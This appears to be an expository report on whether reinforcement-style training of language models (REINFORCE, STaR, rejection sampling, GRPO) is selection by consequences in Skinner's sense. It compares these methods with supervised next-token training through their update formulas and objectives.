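# Is sample-and-reinforce training of language models selection by consequences?

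## Selection by consequences and the question it raises about language models

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and one common way to train them is by trial. Suppose a developer has a model answer the sum 487 + 356 eight times. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One answer adds column by column and reaches 843. Another moves 13 from the second number to the first to get 500 + 343, and also reaches 843. The other six are wrong; one leaves out the carry from the ones column and arrives at 833. A small program compares each result with the right total and marks two answers correct. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make those two more likely, and the developer goes on to the next problem.

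The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that animals acquire new behavior in much this way. An animal does various things, some of them have good consequences, and the animal does those more often. He thought the same kind of causation had produced species, with reproduction as the consequence that mattered, and he called it selection by consequences. The model's training on sums clearly resembles this, but it is harder to say whether the training really is a selection process.

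Some forecasts about AI depend on whether sample-and-reinforce training is selection by consequences. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, collects several rival predictions about what will motivate very capable systems. Some people expect such systems to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect training to give them a set of context-dependent habits of thought, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. According to the essay, these predictions share the justification that a system with any of those motivations would behave in ways that are highly fit under reinforcement learning. "Fit" is a term from evolutionary biology, and it explains something here only if some part of the training plays the role that selection plays in nature.

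### The parts of the training loop

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Training a model means changing these weights.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how documents continue, including news articles, program code and conversations from internet forums. *The persona selection model*, by the AI company Anthropic, likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Pretraining is one form of supervised next-token training, which raises the probability of each next token in a target text. Developers can use the same procedure later, for instance on worked solutions written by mathematicians.

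Given a prompt, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the output ends. The complete output, including any reasoning the model wrote, is a response. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt. The eight answers to the sum are eight draws from one policy, and making two of them "more likely" means moving to a slightly different policy that gives them more probability. The program that marks the answers is a verifier. Sample-and-reinforce training here means any method that samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more probable, whichever algorithm turns the scores into weight changes.

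Engineers classify most of these methods as reinforcement learning, which means learning from scores for one's actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) follows the usual description, in which the language model is an agent and something outside it is the environment. The environment can be as simple as a few lines of code, as it is for the sum. When developers want to train on human preferences, a second model that has learned to predict those preferences serves as the environment.

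Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* recounts that early researchers on artificial learning borrowed the word "reinforcement" from psychology, where it was used in experiments on animals. The shared name is not evidence that the two kinds of learning share a mechanism. People who build learning systems care more about what computes well than about what animals do, and Barto and Dietterich quote Peter Dayan's remark that reinforcement learning has a "tortuous relationship" with the study of conditioning.

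### Skinner's thesis

Skinner set out his position in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), a four-page article in *Science*. He distinguished three levels at which consequences select.

At the level of the species, selection began with a molecule that could reproduce itself. Reproduction was the first consequence, and it led in time to cells, organs and organisms, along with their inborn behavior. That behavior works well only in conditions fairly similar to those in which it was selected.

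Operant conditioning gets around this by letting an individual animal acquire behavior for surroundings its ancestors never met. Skinner thought evolution first had to supply two things. One was a susceptibility to reinforcement, so that certain events strengthen whatever behavior came just before them. The other was a stock of behavior not tied to particular stimuli, because a reflex that always follows its trigger leaves little to select from. His example of such behavior for human speech is the babbling of infants.

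The remaining level is culture. When someone finds a better way to make a tool or grow food, the tool or the food reinforces the practice for that person, which is still only operant conditioning. A culture evolves when such practices help the group that uses them solve its problems. Skinner insisted that the effect on the group selects the practices at this level, regardless of what individual members gain from them.

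Of the three, only operant conditioning runs fast enough to watch from moment to moment. Biologists and anthropologists mostly have to reconstruct what happened, whereas a psychologist can watch what Skinner called "selection in progress" and can even build up a complicated act by setting a graded series of requirements. Language model training is therefore most readily compared with operant conditioning, the individual level of selection, since it takes place within one system and the developer can keep every response and score.

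Skinner meant the thesis to replace explanations by purpose with explanations that cite only past consequences. On this view, a rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, not in order to get food. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, restates the point for present-day psychology: the contingency between response and reinforcer (the dependence of the reinforcer on the response), not the animal, automatically selects behavior. Wasserman suspects that the word "selection" causes trouble because it suggests somebody choosing.

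When a language model is trained this way, an engineer writes the verifier and decides that 843 passes, but that does not by itself rule out selection. Darwin's pigeons, which Wasserman discusses at some length, are a similar case. Darwin argued that nobody planned the fantail, a fancy breed. The breeder who first preferred a bird with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would look like after generations of the same preference. Similarly, the engineer chose the criterion but did not compose the responses, and nobody told the model to solve the sum by rounding up to 500.

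Skinner's abstract describes selection by consequences as a causal mode found "only in living things, or in machines made by living things", and the 1984 reprint of *Selection by consequences* keeps that sentence. Defenders of the comparison could cite it, but it gives them only weak support. In the body of the 1981 article, Skinner writes that a computer can be programmed to *model* natural selection, operant conditioning or the evolution of a culture, provided that a living thing built and programmed it. Selection may or may not occur in a machine that models it, and Skinner did not say which he had in mind. His proviso concerns who made the machine and gives no way to tell whether selection occurs in it.

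### The operant

The basic unit at the individual level is the operant, a class of behavior defined by its effect on the environment. Its consequences change how often it occurs. Skinner's standard example, which he retells in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (2014), is a hungry rat in a box. For several days a dispenser occasionally drops food into a tray, until the rat goes to the tray as soon as it hears the dispenser. Then the experimenter raises a lever slightly, so that it moves down when the rat happens to touch it. The movement closes a circuit that operates the dispenser. After this happens once, the rat begins to press the lever fairly rapidly.

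An operant is defined by its effect, so every push that closes the circuit belongs to the same operant. The rat may use its left paw, its right paw or its nose, with different muscles each time. Likewise, the response to the sum that carried column by column and the one that rounded up have few tokens in common, but the verifier treats them alike because both end in 843.

Other features of the rat's case apply fairly easily to language models. If presses bring food only while a light is on, the rat soon presses when the light is on and seldom when it is off. A prompt plays a similar role for a language model, since a change in how the model responds to a sum need not change how it responds to a request for a poem. If only forceful presses bring food, the rat presses more and more forcefully. If food stops coming, the rat eventually stops pressing, which psychologists call extinction.

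The most important sentence in Skinner's survey for this report is "A response must first occur for other reasons before it is reinforced". Food cannot strengthen a press that the rat never made. Skinner says that a trainer can build a complicated act, which is unlikely to occur whole, by reinforcing its components separately and putting them together at the end, but each component must still first occur on its own.

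### A test with three conditions

Skinner described selection at three levels but gave no strict definition that covered them all. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), a philosopher of biology, an immunologist and a behavior analyst, tried to supply one in *A general account of selection*. They wanted a definition broad enough to include operant learning but narrow enough to exclude some processes. Their account has three elements: replication, variation and environmental interaction. Replication and interaction must alternate repeatedly, in such a way that interaction makes replication differential, meaning that some variants leave more successors than others *because of* how they fared in the environment.

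For operant behavior, variation requires that an animal's acts differ from one occasion to the next, as lever presses differ in force, and that some of the differences affect what happens. The differences must exist before the food arrives. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had already divided operant conditioning this way, into principles that govern which behaviors appear in a situation before reinforcement and principles by which reinforcement then eliminates some of them.

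Environmental interaction requires the act to meet something that can respond differently to different variants. In the box this is the switch. Each press of it succeeds or fails, and the rat lives on either way. The population consists of acts rather than animals, and a single rat can produce all of it. Hull and colleagues stress that most of the interactions that matter for operant behavior include parts of the world outside the organism; the changes in the nervous system are effects of those interactions.

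The replication condition is hard to apply to behavior because it requires later acts to inherit their form from earlier ones. A gene leaves a molecular copy, but a lever press leaves only an altered rat. Skinner acknowledged this difference in *Selection by Consequences* by putting "transmitted" in quotation marks when he applied it to reinforced behavior, which is transmitted only in the sense that it stays in the individual's repertoire. Hull and colleagues still count behavior that recurs through a changed nervous system as replication. Some critics do not, and their objection applies at least as strongly to a language model's weights as to a brain.

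The "because of" in the definition requires rewards to depend on what the model does, as a recent experiment illustrates. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) tests whether earlier control over rewards makes a language model learn faster later on. Two copies of a model each sample eight short sequences of answers per update. One copy receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after one particular sequence and 0.1 after any other. Its yoked twin receives the same rewards, episode by episode, no matter what it answers. Both copies vary their answers, collect rewards, and go through updates that strengthen whatever they had just done when a reward came. But the twin's rewards do not depend on its answers, so they do not select among them, and any answer they strengthen gains by chance.

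Each copy also receives a penalty of 0.2 whenever it gives a certain answer at the first turn. The penalty stands in for the effort of pressing a panel in older experiments on learned helplessness in dogs. The yoked twin does control whether it receives this penalty, so its updates can select against the penalized answer even though its rewards select nothing. Whether a training run contains selection can therefore depend on which consequence is considered, and a single "yes" or "no" may not describe the whole run.

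In the arithmetic case, sampling provides the variation and the verifier provides the interaction. The change to the weights would have to provide the replication. The changed policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. Hull and colleagues emphasize both repetition and waste. They think selection processes generate complexity and novelty mainly because they are so wasteful and inefficient. The failure of six out of eight responses in the arithmetic case is consistent with that view.

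### Selection and instruction

A system can come to fit its environment without selection. The environment might shape the system directly, as a seal shapes wax. Theorists call this instruction.

Immunologists once disagreed about whether antibodies arise by instruction or by selection. On the instructive theory, an invading substance served as a template on which the body molded a matching antibody. Niels Jerne argued instead that an animal cannot be stimulated to make a specific antibody unless it has already made antibodies of that kind before the invader arrives. On his view, the invader selects matching antibodies that already exist and causes the body to make more of them. Gary Cziko quotes this argument in *The Immune System*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*. Another chapter, *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, quotes Jerne's conjecture that "perhaps learning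 is not learning either," meaning that learning in the brain may also prove to be selective.

Jerne's criterion concerns order in time, and it applies well to language models. The response that reached 843 by rounding up was complete before the verifier ran, and the verifier added a mark but no part of the solution. If the developer had instead trained the model to reproduce a textbook's worked solution token by token, the form would have come from outside, whether or not the model would have written that solution itself.

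The verifier had the number 843 stored, so the environment did contain the right form, but the model received only a verdict. The word "incorrect" does not indicate that the total is ten too low or that the error is in the carrying.

Barto and Dietterich draw the same distinction within machine learning, calling reinforcement learning selectional and supervised learning instructional. Their example is a person looking for good reception with a mobile phone. The signal bars show how good the reception is at the current spot but not which way to move, so the person has to try different places. Barto and Dietterich also clarify the term "blind variation", which causes confusion in this literature. An attempt is blind when nobody could have deduced its outcome from what the learner already knew. It need not be uniformly random, and it may draw on a great deal of accumulated knowledge. This matters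 for language models, whose responses to a sum are far from random strings of characters.

The sum differs from Barto and Dietterich's account in one respect. They say exploration is needed because "best" is relative, so the person with the phone cannot know that a spot is the best without having tried others. A correct total can be recognized by itself, like a name in a telephone directory, which is their example of the opposite kind of search. Sampling eight responses is therefore not logically necessary for finding out that one of them is right, but it is necessary for getting a right one to mark if the model produces them only some of the time.

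Not everyone thinks the two kinds of learning differ deeply. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that supervised learning is the central mechanism of modern AI, including game-playing systems. On his account, the labels need not come from a human annotator, as long as some process, however indirect, generates targets that the system can use to evaluate and correct its current guesses. Barto and Dietterich hold that one can always convert a supervised task into a reinforcement task by treating small errors as large rewards, but that the reverse conversion is not possible in general.

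The disagreement is partly about which stage of the loop to look at. Rothschild's description fits the stage after the verifier has marked two responses correct, when a developer can use them as training targets as if they had come from a textbook. It fits less well a step earlier, when the model produced those responses without a target for their wording. The earlier step seems more important for the question of selection, because Jerne's criterion concerns where the form came from, not what happens to it afterwards.

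### Possible answers

The strongest answer would be that sample-and-reinforce training is literally selection. For that to be true, the training would have to meet all three conditions, with the required causal relation between them, in the same sense that operant learning does. Someone who denies that operant learning is selection could accept the parallel and still deny that either one is selection.

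A more cautious answer is that selection occurs only at the level of whole responses, which might become more or less frequent according to their scores, as variants do under selection. On this view, the weights are not selected, because the training procedure calculates their changes directly. The individual steps within a response might not be selected either, since a verifier that checks only the final total does not evaluate them.

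The comparison could also be a useful analogy. In that case, some condition for selection fails, most likely replication, but the selectionist picture still helps researchers choose the right things to measure, such as whether a behavior that appears after training was already present at low frequency in the base model.

Or the label could be empty. Hull and colleagues worried about an account "so general as to be vacuous", and Rothschild worries about the same problem in his own thesis, since in a trivial sense almost any learning problem can be given some evaluative signal. "Selection" would be empty here if it meant only that training makes rewarded responses more probable, which engineers already knew. It would also be empty if every way of training a model passed the test. Supervised next-token training is the natural control because it changes the same weights in the same model without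 requiring a sampled response.

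## How sample-and-reinforce training works

Methods for training a language model on its own scored responses differ in many details, but nearly all of them run the same loop. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce it to a few lines, which come to this:

1. Draw a prompt from a collection, such as a set of arithmetic problems.
2. Sample several responses to it from the model.
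3. Score each response. A verifier usually gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to an incorrect one.
4. Turn the scores into a number for each response that fixes how hard, and in which direction, the training will push on it.
5. Update the model and go back to the first step.

In practice, developers process many prompts at once. Engineers often call the number in step 4 a weight, but the numbers inside the model are also called weights. Below, "response weight" means the number attached to a response, and "model weights" means the numbers inside the model.

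### The update

In Davis and Recht's version of the loop, the last step changes the model weights by this amount:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i} Z_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and Δθ is the change that the update adds to them. The prompt is x, and the M responses to it are y₁ to y_M. For the sum 487 + 356, M was eight. The expression π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy with weights θ assigns to response y_i. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum.

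The symbol ∇_θ denotes the gradient, which lists, for each model weight, the rate at which the log-probability of the response would rise if that model weight increased slightly. A small step in the direction of the gradient makes the response more probable, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less probable. The sign of the response weight, Z_i, determines the direction. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that keeps the step short. Dividing the sum by M gives an average over the sampled responses.

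The verifier's output enters this formula only through Z_i. The gradient itself depends only on the response and the model that produced it. If a developer set every Z_i to 1 and took the responses from a textbook, the same formula would describe supervised next-token training.

The logarithm also corrects for how often the model samples each response. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. Suppose one correct response has a probability of 1% and another has a probability of 20%. The model samples the second twenty times as often, but the formula divides its gradient by a number twenty times as large, so the two effects cancel on average. If the response weight is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, the average update therefore follows the gradient of the total probability of a correct response.

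### REINFORCE

This kind of update is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks of simple units that choose their outputs partly at random. After the network acts, the environment returns one number r, and every unit receives that same number. Each model weight w then changes by

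$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

where α is the learning rate, b is a baseline to compare the reward with, and e is the gradient of the log-probability for that one weight, which Williams called its "characteristic eligibility". The name REINFORCE is an acronym of the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

Williams proved that the average change under any such rule never points away from the gradient of expected reward, and that with one constant learning rate it is proportional to that gradient. A single update may still point away from the gradient, because it depends on what the network happened to do. Williams also extended the rule to tasks in which the network acts for many time steps and receives one reward at the end, by adding up the eligibilities over the steps. This case applies to a language model, which may pick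 hundreds of tokens before the verifier returns a score.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of zero, failures have no direct effect. The two correct responses to the sum get response weights of 1 and the other six get 0. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, the response weights become 0.75 and −0.25, and the update also directly lowers the probability of the failures. The two updates are the same on average, provided the baseline does not depend on the response itself. Even with a baseline of zero, making correct responses more likely makes the others less likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. A well-chosen baseline makes the individual updates less noisy.

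REINFORCE in its original form uses each sample once, right after producing it, and carries on from the updated weights.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used a different method for the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The slow part of the system, called the "expert", was a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing a move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that proposed moves quickly, without searching.

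In each round the apprentice plays games against itself, and the expert chooses a move for positions from those games. A new apprentice then learns to predict the expert's choices. The expert's next search uses this apprentice to choose which moves to explore, so the expert improves too. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, and the final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

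The apprentice learns from a target, as in supervised learning, and gets no score for its own moves. The trial and error happens inside the search, which runs more simulations of moves that do well in simulation. In the better of two versions, the target was each move's share of the simulations, so a poor move stayed in the training data with a small share. Every round trained the network from scratch, but an online version kept the data from all earlier rounds.

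Language model researchers adopted the alternation between finding good behavior and imitating it, but mostly left out the tree search. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as a relative of expert iteration that replaces the expert with ordinary random sampling followed by a check.

### Keeping only the successes

*STaR*, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trains a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Most collections of questions contain answers but no reasoning, so the researchers put about ten worked examples in front of each question and had a base model, GPT-J, write both. They then trained GPT-J on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model wrote the reasoning and answers for the next round, but each round's training started again from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, which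 means fitting the training questions too closely.

STaR generated only one response per question, always taking the most probable token. Responses to the same question therefore didn't vary within a round, and the filter only determined which questions contributed to the training data. The loop also stalled because questions the model kept getting wrong never entered that data.

Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the answer. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then tries to write reasoning that leads to the marked answer. If it succeeds, they add the reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. On arithmetic, the method reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without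 reasoning, and the hints made early progress faster.

The hint complicates the comparison with selection. The model wrote the reasoning itself, but in response to a prompt containing information normally available only to the verifier, and it might never have produced the same text without the hint. Training then strengthens this reasoning as a response to the original question, although the model has so far produced it only with the hint. By Jerne's criterion this is partly instruction, because the answer came from outside and only the reasoning came from the model. Singh and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

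Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used no hints and sampled far more responses. They first trained a model on human-written solutions to school mathematics problems and then drew 100 responses per problem from it. They discarded responses with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. From the rest, they kept one response for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human solutions, and trained the base model on the whole set. They ran this procedure, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, only once. It raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 41.7%.

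Removing duplicates affects what the method favors. That model produced about 53 correct responses per problem but only about five distinct ones. After filtering, a solution that turned up forty times counted the same as one that turned up once. Accuracy was similar when Yuan and colleagues kept the duplicates. The number of distinct solutions seemed to matter more. A model with 33 billion parameters got about 89 of 100 responses right but found fewer than three distinct solutions per problem, and the training did not improve it.

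Singh and colleagues ran several rounds of sampling and filtering, with fresh samples from the latest model each time. They too restarted training from the base model in every round. Compared with continuing from the previous round's model, restarting gave similar results on the trained task and much better results on other tasks. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

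Group relative policy optimization came out of an effort to save memory. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization or PPO, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The response weight is

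$$Z_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_M)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_M)}$$

where r_i is the score of response i and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

For the sum with two correct responses out of eight, the scores are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58, so the total upward and downward pushes are equal.

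*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula. If a fraction p of responses succeeds, each correct response gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each incorrect one gets −√(p/(1−p)). With one success in eight, the success would get a weight of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With six successes in eight, each success would get +0.58 and each failure −1.73. GRPO therefore gives more weight to each response with the rarer outcome for that prompt.

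When all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the rewards produce no update. This fits Hull and colleagues' definition of selection, which requires some variants to fare better than others. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the update is an average over all pairs of responses in the group. A pair contributes only if its two scores differ, and it then makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. Eight responses form 28 pairs. If two of the responses are correct, 12 pairs contain one success and one failure, and the other 16 contribute nothing.

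GRPO also limits the update in two ways. The first, called clipping, matters when developers make several updates from the same batch of responses. Because the model changes between those updates, GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the intended direction, the token stops contributing. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. It is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty does not depend on the verifier's scores, so it is not a consequence of behavior in Skinner's sense. It pulls a response back toward its frequency under the reference model even if that response keeps earning reward.

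*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, about 144,000 questions, and one update per batch. The scores came from a model trained on whether answers were correct, so this first use of GRPO was not strictly RLVR. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that made GRPO widely known, was trained with it, using verifiers. Mroueh distinguishes several kinds of check. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run generated code against tests. A rule can also check whether the output follows a required format.

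### What happens to failures and to earlier rounds

The methods differ in what they do with failed responses, how recently the current model generated its samples, and which model weights each round of training starts from.

| Method | Failed responses | Source of the samples | Start of each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | No effect with a zero baseline, otherwise pushed down | Current model | Latest weights |
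| Expert iteration | No score for the apprentice's own moves | Search guided by the latest network | New network |
| STaR | Dropped, then retried with the answer as a hint | Latest model, once per round | Base model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) | Dropped | A fine-tuned model, once | Base model, one round only |
| GRPO | Pushed down, unless the whole group fails | Current or slightly older model | Latest weights |

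Training only on correct responses can work almost as well as training on failures too. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on mathematics with two fairly small models. Its rejection-sampling method kept drawing new responses from the current model and trained only on the correct ones. With the same ratio correction and clipping that GRPO uses, this method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 56.1%. GRPO, which also trains on incorrect responses, reached 56.3%.

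Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE to the prompts on which every response failed. Their REINFORCE scored a failure as −1 and used no baseline, so on these prompts it made every sampled response less likely and had no correct response to reinforce. This method reached 53.9%, and it reached 56.4% when they dropped the prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

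Training on failures still helped. The method that trained only on successes improved faster at first, but its responses soon became less varied, and GRPO eventually overtook it. These results may not hold for much larger models or for tasks other than mathematics, but they are evidence against the idea that the training depends on making failed responses less likely.

Fresh samples from the current model seem to matter more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the initial model's responses with a version that kept sampling from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later.

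The starting point of each round determines what passes from one round to the next. In REINFORCE and GRPO, the updated model weights carry over, and the responses are no longer needed after the update. In STaR and in Singh and colleagues' method, the developer sets aside the last round's weights, so earlier training affects the next model only through the last model's responses that passed the filter. If anything is inherited in sample-and-reinforce training, it is therefore not the same thing in all of these methods.

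### What the methods maximize

Let t be the probability that a model answers a given prompt correctly, which is the total probability of all responses the verifier would accept. The set of these responses resembles an operant, since it includes every accepted response regardless of the route taken to the answer.

Davis and Recht show that, with scores of 1 and 0, each of the main methods on average follows the gradient of some function h(t) that always increases with t. The methods therefore all favor more correct answers. They differ in the slope of h, which determines how much a small gain in t on one prompt counts compared with the same gain on another.

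| Method | h(t) | Slope | Prompt solved 1% of the time | Prompt solved 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log t | 1/t | 100 | 2 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √t | 1/√(t(1−t)) | about 10 | 2 |

For REINFORCE, raising the success rate from 1% to 2% on a hard prompt counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on an easier one. Rejection sampling weights gains by proportion, so doubling from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling from 50% to 100%. GRPO falls between the two on hard prompts. It is also symmetrical, so a prompt the model solves 99% of the time gets the same slope, about 10, as one it solves 1% of the time.

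"Rejection sampling" here means a version that averages over the correct responses to each prompt, so a prompt with one success counts as much as a prompt with seven. If a developer instead pools all the correct responses into a single update, prompts with more successes count for more, and the function is t again.

The figures of 100 and 10 are limits for very large groups of responses. A model that solves a prompt 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, and the prompt then produces no update under either rejection sampling or GRPO. With eight responses, Davis and Recht's formulas give slopes on the two prompts of about 7.7 and 2.0 for rejection sampling and about 2.6 and 1.9 for GRPO, so GRPO loses most of its extra emphasis on hard prompts.

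Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to t itself. On a single prompt, the functions all rank policies in the same order. If a model could represent any policy, the best one under every function would be one that always answers correctly. The choice of function matters because a real model learns many prompts at once with limited training.

The fact that training climbs a mathematical function doesn't settle whether it is also selection. Nobody can compute the gradient of t directly for a language model, because that would mean adding up every correct response the model could give. The procedure uses only the sampled responses and their scores, and the function describes what happens on average when it does. Climbing a gradient and selecting among samples may well be two descriptions of the same process. The functions do show that these objectives contain no preference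 among correct responses. For example, none of them gives more credit for rounding 487 up to 500 than for carrying column by column.

### The versions in use in 2026

GRPO and its close relatives are still the usual choice for RLVR. Zhou and colleagues call GRPO a foundational algorithm and group its many successors by whether they change how it estimates the gradient, change the objective, or make training more efficient.

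Two training runs from 2026 show how much the settings vary. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, kept the group average but did not divide by the standard deviation. By Davis and Recht's analysis, this returns the objective to t, as in REINFORCE. The developers also left out the KL penalty, because their two graphics processors could not also hold the reference model. They multiplied a score for accuracy by a score for format, so a correct answer in an unacceptable format could receive a reward of zero. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trained a model to classify text as safe or unsafe, kept a small KL penalty. Each step used 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. It also raised the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more likely and the responses more varied.

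Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch the KL penalty off entirely. Lambert also writes that clipping can cut off the contribution of a rare but important token, such as the start of a key reasoning step, just as that token begins to gain probability. One successor, GSPO, computes a single ratio for the whole response because the reward also applies to the whole response. Another, CISPO, limits the size of the ratio but lets every token keep contributing.

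Strictly on-policy training has become rare. A reasoning model may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for one answer, and most processors would sit idle if they all waited for the slowest response. Developers therefore let some processors generate responses while others update the model, so the policy may have changed by the time a response is scored. According to Lambert, even identical model weights can give slightly different probabilities in the software that samples and the software that trains. Developers compensate with ratios like the one in GRPO, and cap these ratios so a few mismatched tokens cannot dominate an update.

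## How it differs from supervised next-token training

There is a serious case that sample-and-reinforce training does not differ from supervised next-token training at all. Both move the model's weights along the gradient of a text's log-probability. Davis and Recht observe that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. The idea is older than RLVR, and Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) made it the title of an article, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. If it doesn't matter that the model generates the outputs, then supervised next-token training is selection as well, and calling RLVR selection doesn't distinguish it from supervised training.

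### Supervised training as a limiting case

Davis and Recht strengthen the case with a construction. Suppose a textbook contains a worked solution to 487 + 356. The developer could train on it directly, or could sample responses from the model, discard any that differ from the textbook solution by even one token, and update on the first exact match. That match is the textbook solution, so the update is the same. But the second method has all the parts of sample-and-reinforce training: varied responses, a check that passes or fails them, and an update that makes the passing one more probable.

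Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write out the identity behind this. ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is supervised next-token training applied after pretraining.) With y* for the target text, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

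The left side is the supervised update. The right side is an average over responses sampled from the model, so each response is weighted by its probability. The reward **1**[y = y*] is 1 if the response matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. Only the target has a nonzero reward, and its weight cancels the probability in the denominator, which leaves the left side. Dividing by the target's probability makes up for how rarely the model would sample it.

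The model would very rarely produce the exact target text by sampling. Suppose the target is 100 tokens long and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5, which is fairly high. The probability of the whole text is 0.5 to the power of 100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so one match would take about 10³⁰ samples on average. At a billion responses per second, that would take around 40 trillion years. RLVR on the same sum needs only a few samples, because the verifier accepts any response that ends in 843.

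Supervised training is therefore a limiting case of sample-and-reinforce training in which only one text is accepted. Skinner's operant included every movement that closed the switch. The equivalent of supervised training would be to feed the rat only if it repeated one particular press, muscle by muscle. The procedure remains well defined as the set of accepted responses shrinks, but it would become impossible to run long before only one response was left.

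*GFT* (2026) interprets the identity slightly differently, describing supervised training as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. But the high variance arises only in the imagined procedure, where the model has to sample the target to be rewarded. Real supervised training reads the target from a file, so it gets the same update every time.

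Wu and colleagues also use the identity to look for a fault in supervised training. When only one text is acceptable, the probability of a correct response, t, is the probability of that text. Supervised training then maximizes log t, as rejection sampling does, so it pushes hardest on the targets to which the model gives the lowest probability. Wu and colleagues think this is one reason supervised training generalizes poorly. Their remedy multiplies the update by the target's probability. For a whole response, this would turn log t into t, the objective of REINFORCE, although in practice they apply it one token at a time. On five mathematics benchmarks, ordinary supervised training raised a small model's average score from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the modified version raised it to 31.6%. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that the remedy is unstable on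 some other tasks. The remedy changes how hard the training pushes on each part of a text, but the text still comes from the same file.

### What the formula leaves out

The identity shows that two procedures would change the weights by the same amount on average, but not that the same kind of process produces the change. The formula takes a text as input and contains nothing about the text's history, whereas Hull and colleagues' definition of selection is almost entirely about history: what varied, how it interacted with its environment, and what happened as a result.

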